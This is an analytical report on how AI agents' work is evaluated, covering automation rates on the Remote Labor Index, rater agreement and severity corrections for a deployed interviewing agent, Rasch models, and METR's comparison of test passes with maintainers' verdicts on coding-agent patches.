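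A yes-or-no verdict can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose the quality of an agent's outputs follows a bell curve and raters accept everything above a fixed cut-off. If they accept 2.5% of outputs, raising the average quality by half a standard deviation increases acceptance to about 7%. If they already accept 21%, the same improvement increases it to about 38%.

### Comparing agents that mostly fail

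To measure progress among rejected outputs, raters also compared two agents' work on the same project. They judged which output was closer to being acceptable and which had the higher overall quality, and they could call a tie on either question. The first judgment decides the comparison unless both outputs are acceptable, in which case the second does. For example, an attractive video that ignores the brief loses to a plainer one that nearly satisfies it.

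Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25, and also used the verdicts comparing agents' work with the freelancers'. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these results and converted its estimates to Elo scores, with human work fixed at 1,000. On this scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Manus, a general-purpose agent, came first with 509 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 411. The 98-point gap means Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini.

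The automation rate barely distinguishes these agents. Raters accepted Manus's work on six projects and Gemini's on two, and this difference is not statistically significant, regardless of how many of the accepted projects overlap.

The Elo scores are less useful for estimating how far agents are from human standards. Manus's deficit of 491 points implies a 5.6% chance of beating the freelancer, but its automation rate, the share of projects on which raters found its work at least as good as the freelancer's, was 2.5%. For Gemini, the scores imply a 3.3% chance, but the automation rate was 0.8%. The Elo model places agents and freelancers on a single scale, and apparently no set of scores fits both the comparisons between agents and the comparisons with freelancers well.

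### From 2.5% to 21%

The automation rate rose slowly at first and then quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |

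In October 2026 Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, listed GPT-6 Astra second with 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 17.9%. GPT-6 Astra was one project behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the two are practically tied. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of accepted projects out of 240 and don't account for rater error.

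A better setup may explain part of the rise. At launch, some agents had a default limit of one hour per project, and none spent more than $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent criticises each output so that the first can revise it. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original setup had limited the models' performance. But they report that the researchers had extended the time limit and added software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored about 4%.

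The automation rate counts a small project as much as a large one. Manus's six accepted projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the benchmark's total value of $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Claude's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

### What 94.4% agreement means

At launch, raters agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, which sounds like near-certainty. But two raters who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree even more often:

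0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1%

With these figures, Cohen's kappa would be (0.944 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about −0.15. If each rater had accepted 30% of projects, chance agreement would be 58%, and the same 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.87.

The raters' actual kappa can't have been as low as −0.15, however. Every disagreement involves one rater who accepted the output, so two raters who disagree on 5.6% of outputs must each accept at least 2.8% on average. If both accept the same share a, then

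κ = 1 − 0.056 / (2a(1 − a))

| Share each rater accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa at 94.4% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 58.0% | 0.87 |

An individual rater can accept more than the final 2.5% of outputs, because an output counts as accepted only if a majority of raters accept it.

According to the paper's appendix, Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited the raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. The final instructions produced the 94.4% agreement. They don't give the size of the subset or its acceptance rate. The main text describes a majority vote of three raters, while the appendix describes two raters, with a third added to break ties. The 85% target was a weak safeguard, since raters who rejected everything without looking would have agreed 100% of the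 time.

We can still make a rough estimate of kappa if we assume that three raters judged each output, that the 94.4% is an average over pairs of raters, and that the majority accepted 1.7% of outputs, the average for the six agents at launch. When a panel splits two to one, two of its three pairs disagree, so the 5.6% disagreement between pairs means that panels split on 8.4% of outputs. If all the majority acceptances were unanimous, each rater accepted 4.5% of outputs on average and kappa was about 0.35. If they were all two-to-one decisions, each rater accepted 3.4% on average and kappa was about 0.14.

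On this estimate, the raters agreed more often than they would have by chance, but a second rater would have accepted only 17% to 38% of the outputs that the first accepted, far below the overall agreement of 94.4%. Kappa could be higher if the researchers later overturned many acceptances, because the raters' original acceptance rate would then have been above 1.7%.

In the comparisons between agents, raters gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.36. The 33% assumes that raters used the three possible answers equally often. If 60% of answers were ties and the rest were evenly split, chance agreement would be 44% and the corrected figure would be 0.23. Once corrected for chance, the 56.9% may reflect about as much real agreement as the 94.4%.

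Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as outputs become more complex, and suggest using more experienced raters and giving them more time. Agreement would probably fall even if the raters remained equally reliable, because acceptance is no longer rare. With a kappa of 0.35 and an acceptance rate of 21%, two raters would agree only 78% of the time. Scale Labs was still quoting 94.4% agreement in July 2026, although the leading agent's acceptance rate had risen to 15.8%.

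### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

When acceptance is rare, a few mistakes can greatly change the measured rate. If an agent's true acceptance rate is 2.5% and raters wrongly accept 2% of its bad outputs, the measured rate nearly doubles. The researchers therefore rechecked every acceptance.

They checked far fewer rejections. Two of them evaluated 50 randomly chosen outputs and found no wrong rejections, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But 5.8% of 240 projects is about 14, more than twice the six that Manus completed, so Manus's true automation rate could still be around 8%. Rechecking all the acceptances but only a sample of the rejections also tends to lower the measured automation rate, because it mainly removes errors that favour the agent.

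An automated grader had more trouble with wrong acceptances. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its developers adjusted the threshold so that the grader accepted about 3% of four earlier models' outputs, close to the 3.3% that people accepted. They then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated grader |
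|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The grader accepted only 3% of the earlier models' outputs, so it can have wrongly accepted at most about 3% of the bad ones. It must have wrongly accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad outputs, even if it recognised every good one. It therefore accepted bad work more often as the models improved, and the threshold that worked for the earlier models was no longer adequate for GPT-5.5.

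The grader still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its leniency mainly inflated the acceptance rates.

One of GPT-5.5's outputs shows how a grader can go wrong. The brief asked for realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking one with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch this. A human rater in a hurry could also miss it, so raters may need more than the 20 minutes they had at launch.

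### Why GDPval's scores were so much higher

GDPval came out within weeks of the Remote Labor Index. Its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals, while a different leader in the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects. The gap is also wide when the same model is compared on both. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons in GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

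The main reason is probably the kind of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, typically delivered as text or Microsoft Office files, while the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of multimedia projects. The index also excludes content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so its automation rate is probably lower than the rate for remote work in general.

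The projects also take people longer, an average of 29 hours compared with 7 for GDPval, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Agents can fail at transcribing music even when a skilled person could do it quickly, while current models finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

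Unlike GDPval, the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. This requirement should rarely change whether work passes, because the researchers kept only projects where the freelancer's version was acceptable, so equally good work should be acceptable too.

The instructions to raters could matter more. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare unlabelled outputs, and each comparison took over an hour. Raters for the Remote Labor Index knew which version was the freelancer's, were trained to recognise common AI faults and rejected the work as soon as they found a critical flaw. These conditions probably made them stricter, although a short inspection can also miss errors.

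Still, a corrupted file would fail under any rating instructions, and so would an eight-second video for a client who ordered eight minutes. Having the same raters answer both questions about the same outputs would show how much of the gap comes from the question and how much from the work, but neither team ran that experiment.

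## A deployed interviewing agent: when the reviewers change

A firm that uses an agent every day has to compare ratings from different months to know whether the agent is getting better or worse. If the reviewers change in the meantime, the average rating can change even though the agent hasn't, or stay flat while the agent improves. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found the second case with Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara's average score barely changed between March and August 2026, but after correcting for who gave the scores, they estimate that it rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

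Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 real interviews, in 14 batches roughly two weeks apart. This was a small sample, as Zara conducted 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. A reviewer scored each recording on a rubric with nine families of checks. Five concern the conversation: its structure, its coherence, the pace of the agent's speech, how the agent handles interruptions, and how long it pauses before replying (latency). Three concern the technology, covering freezes, sound quality, and whether sound and picture match (audio-visual sync). The ninth is the interview's outcome. Most of the rubric therefore concerns how well the call ran rather than whether Zara assessed the candidate correctly. A family's score is the share of its checks that the interview passed, and the index is the mean of the nine family scores, converted to standard deviations. Reviewers also gave an overall impression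 from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

The data come from micro1, and one of the two authors, Mark Esposito, is the firm's chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's faculty page *Professor Mark Esposito*. He therefore has an interest in the agent's success, and the conclusion that Zara improved depends on a correction that he and his co-author chose. That is a reason to examine the correction closely.

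### How a stricter reviewer hid the improvement

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer, C, scored only 47 recordings. In the batches A and B shared, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. A recording's score depended much more on who watched it than on when the interview took place. Batch alone explains only 1.4% of the variance in the index, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

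Zhang and Esposito apply the basic rating model to a whole batch:

batch average = agent's level + sum of (each reviewer's share of the batch × that reviewer's severity) + error

Only differences in severity matter here, so A's severity is set to zero, which makes B's −0.79. If B scores half a batch, the average falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40, even if the agent is as good as before. If the agent has meanwhile improved by 0.53, the raw average rises by only 0.13.

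The actual figures are similar. A scored the whole batch of 9 May, and B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the batch of 10 August, or 43%. B's severity lowered the August average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The corrected average rose by 0.48 between the two dates, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. (The estimate of 0.53 covers the longer period from late March and smooths out noise between batches.)

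Differences in rater severity don't distort a comparison when every rater scores everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams that wrote creative proposals with or without AI, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, which brought Krippendorff's alpha close to zero. But all four scored every submission, so these differences could not change which teams came out ahead.

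### Correcting the scores step by step

The correction works because A and B scored interviews from the same batches. Suppose they gave these average scores, which are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Batch | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |
| August | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| September | none | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In August, A and B each scored half of the batch. Both watched the same agent in the same fortnight, so the 0.80 gap between their averages estimates how much more harshly B scores than A. Adding 0.80 to B's scores gives an August average of 0.60. The agent therefore improved by 0.50 from May to August, compared with 0.10 in the raw averages.

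The correction also works for September, when A was absent. B's average rose by 0.10 after August, so the agent improved by another 0.10, to 0.70 on A's scale. The raw averages show a drop of 0.30.

With nine shared batches, Zhang and Esposito fit a single regression with one term for each batch and one for each reviewer. They then smooth the batch estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The resulting path shows how much the agent changed on A's scale, but not whether A or B judged the interviews correctly, so it doesn't help decide whether the agent meets a fixed standard.

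Each recording seems to have had only one reviewer. Of the 335 recordings in the largest batch, B scored 188 and A scored 147. We therefore can't calculate a kappa or an intraclass correlation for individual interviews, and A and B could have disagreed about which calls in a batch were the bad ones without anyone noticing. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers.

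### What the correction assumes

The gap between A and B measures severity only if their interviews were equally difficult on average. If B had received harder interviews, part of the 0.79 gap would reflect that difficulty, and the correction would add too much. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the agent's true improvement from May to August would be the raw 0.13.

As a check, Zhang and Esposito calculated the trend from A's scores alone. It was 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 for the corrected scores of both reviewers. This test needs no estimate of B's severity, but it wouldn't detect a biased assignment. A scored everything until May, and if she then kept the easier half, her average would have gone up.

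The pattern of B's scores is better evidence against a biased assignment. If B had been given worse calls, they should have had more faults of every kind. But B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency and only 0.13 below on conversation structure, where reviewers deducted points most often. The two largely agreed on freezes and audio-visual sync, and B flagged fewer critical failures than A. A likelier explanation is that A and B disagreed about how long a pause is too long, whereas both could easily recognize a frozen video.

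Since B's severity differs between families, subtracting the same amount from each would leave some of them wrong. Latency would look worse than it is and conversation structure would look better, and engineers might fix the wrong thing.

The correction also assumes that severity stays constant. The gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine shared batches, more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.015), but with no upward or downward trend. On 1 June the gap was 0.53, and B scored 51% of the batch. Correcting by 0.79 may therefore have added about 0.13 too much (0.51 × 0.26) to that batch. That is small relative to the rise over the whole period, but it matters for judging how good the agent was in early June.

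A stable gap does not rule out a change that both reviewers share. If A and B both became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, perhaps because they got used to the agent's habits, that alone would produce the estimated trend. The firm could test this by mixing some March recordings into a later batch without identifying them to the reviewers. If the old recordings scored higher than before, the reviewers' standards would have changed.

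The interviews could also have become easier or harder. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and referrals made up 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings include no information about the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito could not correct for either change.

These results also come from one firm and, in effect, two reviewers. The 0.79 compares only B with A, so it is weak evidence of how much two reviewers would usually differ.

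### The many-facet Rasch model

An established alternative is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is anything that can systematically affect a mark, such as the person examined, the task, the criterion or the rater. In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Eckes recommends the model for language exams, where a candidate's result may otherwise depend on the luck of drawing a lenient examiner. For work scored on several criteria, the formula is the one that Katoch and colleagues use to rank AI models, with a criterion's difficulty in place of a task's:

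log odds of mark k over mark k − 1 = agent's level − criterion's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for mark k

Unlike in the batch equation, severity is positive for a strict reviewer. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of the higher mark to the chance of the lower one. For example, an interview might either pass or fail a check, with a threshold of 0. If the agent's level is 2 points above the criterion's difficulty, a reviewer with a severity of 0 passes it 88% of the time and one with a severity of 1 passes it 73% of the time. The software estimates the levels, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best fit all the marks. An evaluator can then calculate the marks an agent would have received from a reviewer of average severity.

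The model handles scores near the top of the scale better than a fixed correction does. One extra point of severity lowers a pass rate of 50% to 27%, but a pass rate of 98% only to 95%. If the agent improves, two reviewers' scores can therefore converge even if neither reviewer changes. A fixed correction would still add the old, larger gap.

The standard version makes strong assumptions of its own. As Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, it treats all raters as equally consistent. It also assumes each rater is equally severe on every criterion, which clearly isn't true of reviewer B. The paper's extended model lets a rater's severity vary with the criterion and with the person rated. It also allows for the effect of the previous performance, since an ordinary interview may look worse right after an excellent one. But each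 addition needs more data to estimate, and with small panels Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating how raters in general are distributed.

Other versions allow severity to drift over time. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) assumes that a rater's severity in each session follows a bell curve centred on their severity in the previous session. The width of the curve shows how much the rater drifts, so it is close to zero for a steady rater. Using the previous session makes the estimates more accurate than treating each session separately. The model can track one reviewer who gradually becomes stricter than the others, but if the whole panel drifts together, the agent still appears to have changed.

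Automated graders need the same treatment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the many-facet model to human and automated ratings of summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet model to place 33 language models on a scale based on human ratings of hate speech, and found that more capable language models tended to have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful (a correlation of 0.52). A firm that upgrades its automated grader is changing its reviewer, so it should have the old and new versions score some of the same outputs before comparing their averages.

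### Reviewers who never overlap

Neither method can separate a reviewer's severity from the agent's quality if the reviewers' work doesn't overlap. Suppose A had left in May after a last batch that averaged 0.10, and B had scored everything afterwards, with an average of −0.20. The agent could be unchanged and B 0.30 stricter than A. The agent could also have improved by 0.50 while B is 0.80 stricter, or got worse by 0.50 while B is 0.20 more lenient. All three explanations fit the scores, and scoring thousands more interviews wouldn't distinguish them.

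*Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for Linacre's Winsteps software, explains that in such cases the program reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Comparisons within each group of connected raters are still valid, but comparisons between groups are not. If rater A shares a batch with rater B, and B shares another with rater C, the scores of A and C are comparable through B, even if A and C share none.

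An evaluator who discovers the problem afterwards has to add an assumption, such as that the reviewers are equally strict or that the two sets of performances are equally good on average. The second assumption is reasonable when an exam board assigns candidates to panels at random. For a deployed agent, it would mean assuming that the agent hasn't changed, when the firm wants to find out whether it has.

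It is safer to have both reviewers score some of the same recordings. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) compared ways of assigning raters when most performances get only one rating. Among these, errors were smallest when all raters scored the same linking set of performances, though still larger than when two raters scored every performance. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings come in, because raters may not follow the plan. In the worst case, they never change partners, so the pairs are never linked.

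### High scores and serious failures

Zara passed most of the checks nearly all the time. The median family got full marks in more than 90% of recordings, and coherence and freezes got full marks in 99%. The nine family averages have a mean of about 0.975 out of 1, so the change of 0.53 standard deviations is a small one near the top of the scale. Much of that change comes from conversation structure, where the corrected share of interviews with a deduction fell from 63% to 23%. Only this trend remains statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing nine families at once. Four families didn't change noticeably, but three of those had almost no room to improve.

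After correction and smoothing, the critical-failure rate began at 2.8%, peaked at 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by 10 August. It ended close to where it started, while the index rose over the same period. Even at Zara's lowest weekly volume, a 2.5% rate would mean 800 failed job interviews a week.

In the two batches after a large software update on 12 April, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations compared with the two batches before it, but the critical-failure rate also rose by 4.7 percentage points. Four batches are too few to prove that the update caused either change. Still, the results show a weakness of using an average, which can rise because conversations are tidier even when more interviews break down.

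The critical-failure figures are less certain than the index. Audio-visual sync problems account for 73% of the failures, and micro1 discovered in August that when a candidate reconnected, a second recording could overwrite the first. Some of the failures may therefore have been recording faults in interviews that went well.

The fixed correction for severity also works poorly for these rare events. B's critical-failure rate was 7.2 points below A's on 21 May, but the gap was at most 0.6 points from mid-July on. Using the average gap of 2.2 points adds about 1 point to the August rate, when the two reviewers barely differed. The final rate may have been closer to 1.5% than 2.5%, so the fall from the peak may have been larger.

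A test version of Zara, which never reached candidates in that form, probably had a serious fault that none of the rubric's checks covered and that showed only in reviewers' overall impressions. Between May and early July, their average impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index fell by only 0.13 standard deviations. One reviewer gave nearly all of these scores, so a change of panel can't explain the drop. That reviewer may have become harder to please, but this is less likely because impressions of the live version were flat in the same weeks.

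### How quickly a score goes out of date

Even a perfectly corrected score describes the agent as it was during the last batch. Zhang and Esposito estimate how fast that information ages by treating unexplained changes in the agent's level as random steps. The uncertainty h weeks after the last batch is then

√(P + qh)

P is the variance of the latest estimate, and q is the variance added each week by changes that don't coincide with a logged update. For the index, the weekly standard deviation of those changes is 0.086, so q is about 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. After h weeks without new ratings, the variance is therefore about 0.003 + 0.0074h. The largest change around an update was 0.20 standard deviations, and the variance reaches the square of that, 0.04, when h = 5. After about five weeks, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large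 had occurred.

Five weeks is a very rough figure because fourteen batches provide little information about q. The 95% interval for q corresponds to anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The index also moved in a few jumps rather than steadily. Most of the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May, and without it the estimate of q falls to zero. A score may therefore stay accurate for months and then suddenly become outdated.

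The log of code changes doesn't explain the late-May jump. Someone may have changed a setting that the log doesn't cover, the supplier may have updated its model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. An evaluator can plan a new batch after each update, but also needs regular batches to catch unannounced changes. The uncertainty in the critical-failure rate after twelve weeks is 2.9 percentage points, so the firm could hardly have told a rate near the May peak from one near the August low.

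### Support tickets as an outside check

Candidates who complain to micro1's support desk don't use the reviewers' rubric, so their tickets provide separate evidence about the agent. From May to September 2026, the desk received an average of 46 interview-related tickets a day and 312 about other technical issues. The ratio of interview-related tickets to other technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. Both kinds come from the same users through the same system, so the ratio cancels out changes in overall traffic or in how staff sort tickets.

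The number of interview-related tickets rose by 3.7% a month, which was not statistically significant. Technical tickets grew faster, so the ratio of interview-related to technical tickets may have improved only because there were more technical tickets. But interview-related tickets also fell by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews, which makes that explanation less likely.

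The tickets fit the corrected scores, which rose, but not the raw scores, which stayed flat. The fit is loose, though. A steady fall of 10% a month would have lowered the ratio by about a third between May and September, but Zhang and Esposito put the reduction at 23%. Tickets per interview also rose in June and July before falling, even though the largest jump in the index had come by 1 June.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because tickets measure complaints, not failures. If 50 in every 1,000 interviews fail and one in ten of those candidates complains, there are five tickets. If only one in thirteen complains, tickets fall by 23% even though the agent fails just as often. At micro1, tickets may instead understate the improvement, because fewer of the later candidates came through referrals, and people who know nobody at the firm may be more willing to complain.

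The tickets also don't show that the reviewers' work caused the improvement. The firm evaluated the whole deployment, so there is no comparison group. Reviewers produced findings every fortnight, but the firm changed the live agent's behaviour only three times, and none of the logged code changes cites a finding. About 63% of the groups of code changes came within a week of the reviewers finishing half a batch, and 67% would be expected by chance. The engineers may have found the faults through their own tests.

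Zhang and Esposito instead calculate what share of the reduction in tickets the reviews would have to cause to cover their cost. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and by September the estimated reduction was 428 tickets a month. If each ticket costs the firm $100, the reviews break even if they cause 18% of that reduction. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time and uses the favourable September figure.

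An employer may still learn nothing useful about a candidate from a call without faults. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments that tested whether micro1's AI interviewer gives employers useful information. Two of the four authors work at micro1. In the first experiment, some recruiters saw only candidates' CVs and an automated CV score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. Hiring managers who didn't know which group a candidate came from passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

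The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true benefit could be from about 1 to 34 points. The second experiment made the AI interview part of a normal hiring process and found a difference of 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8. This result is compatible with no benefit. Both experiments covered junior technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues expect the reports to help most, and neither measured how well people did the job once hired.

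Candidates bear much of the burden. In *Zara* (2025), an earlier paper on the agent, 400 candidate ratings averaged 4.37 out of 5, but people who gave up on the interview may not have rated it. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, about 75% of invited candidates never completed the AI interview. Reviewers score recordings of completed interviews, so those candidates don't lower Zara's quality score.

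## Software work: passing tests, maintainers' verdicts and developers' own estimates

Evaluators can judge a coding agent's patch in three ways. Automatic tests give a completion rate, maintainers' decisions on whether to merge the patch (add it to the project's official code) give an acceptance rate, and the time it saves a developer comes closest to measuring usefulness. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, has studied all three in open-source software, with widely differing results. Maintainers accepted only about 100 of 265 patches that had passed the tests, and developers in a randomised trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

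### What a passed test shows

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from open-source Python projects. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), its creators started from changes that maintainers had merged to resolve an issue and that also modified a test file. They kept a change only if at least one test failed without it and passed with it. Engineers then removed tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests. An agent gets the issue and the old code and writes a patch. Epoch AI says the patch must pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and those that already passed.

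A faulty patch can pass its tests because they try only some of the possible inputs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) looked at patches that agents had submitted for Django, a web framework. For at least 83 issues, an agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed a stronger set. The researchers also rechecked 30 patches that had passed both sets and found that three gave a wrong result for some input that no test had tried.

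Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that particular change, so other valid solutions may fail them. For example, if the task is to write a clearer error message, the test might pass only the original author's wording. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed in some way.

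### Fifteen patches under full review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and asked whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

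| Fault | Patches that passed (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The fault in the first row was the only one whose frequency differed greatly between patches that passed the tests and patches that failed. The other faults were about as common in both groups, so test results were little help in predicting them.

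But four passing patches is a small sample. Even if maintainers would accept 38% of such patches, as they did in METR's later study, none of the four would be acceptable about 15% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they didn't review any human-written patches in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those they would have rejected.

A patch that no maintainer would merge can still save time. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. The original work took about 78 minutes, so repairing the average patch would take 36 minutes less. A developer who spent longer than that on instructing the agent, waiting for it and understanding its code would have finished sooner by working alone. METR calls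 the repair times very rough because its staff estimated them by comparing the patches with the human solution.

### Maintainers review patches that had passed

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

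METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, only that some came from people. The maintainers may have guessed in some cases, because AI models have recognisable habits and the human solutions were already in the public code. They reviewed patches on GitHub, as they do at work, but without the usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included new tests. Ignoring new tests helped the agents, since too few tests was the only fault that all four passing patches shared in the 2025 review.

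Averaged over the five models, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 points lower than the share that passed. This implies that they accepted roughly 100 of the 265 passing patches, or 38%. For each rejection they named a main reason:

- The patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

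Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional passes failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

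METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls to 50%:

| Model | Issues passed | Task length at 50%, by tests | Task length at 50%, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
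| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by tests but joint last by maintainers' verdicts. The order in the last column is uncertain, because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate. The gap between the last two columns is much more certain, but part of it comes from strict reviewing, because the last column appears to use the maintainers' raw verdicts.

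### Why human-written patches belong in the sample

An acceptance rate of 38% could mean that most of the patches were bad or that the maintainers were strict. To distinguish the two, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches, a random half of the original solutions to the same issues. The four maintainers accepted 68% of these, although the projects had already merged all of them and a reviewer who applied the original standard consistently would have accepted nearly every one.

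They may have been stricter than the colleagues who merged the patches years earlier, or the projects' standards may have risen. They may also have been inconsistent, so that a borderline patch passed on one day and failed on another. The baseline can't separate these explanations, and apparently only one maintainer judged each patch, so there is no kappa to help. But whatever the cause, the same strictness and inconsistency presumably affected the agents' patches. METR therefore divides one acceptance rate by the other:

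adjusted share = 38% / 68% = about 55%

So even after the correction, maintainers would turn down nearly half of the patches that passed.

The division assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let s be the share of agents' patches that deserve merging and f the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't:

accepted share = 0.68 × s + f × (1 − s)

s is 55% if f = 0 and 48% if f = 10%. The baseline is also uncertain, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. With 47 patches, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted share from about 47% to 70%. If some maintainers recognised the human solutions and approved them with less scrutiny, the baseline is too high and the correction too small.

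A single baseline for all four reviewers can't correct for differences between them. After adjustment, the gap between passing and acceptance was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the agents may have written worse code for that project, or that maintainer may be stricter than the others. Separate baselines would help, but dividing 47 patches among three projects would make each baseline very imprecise.

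The comparison between people and agents was also unequal, because the human authors had usually revised their patches after feedback, whereas each agent had a single attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

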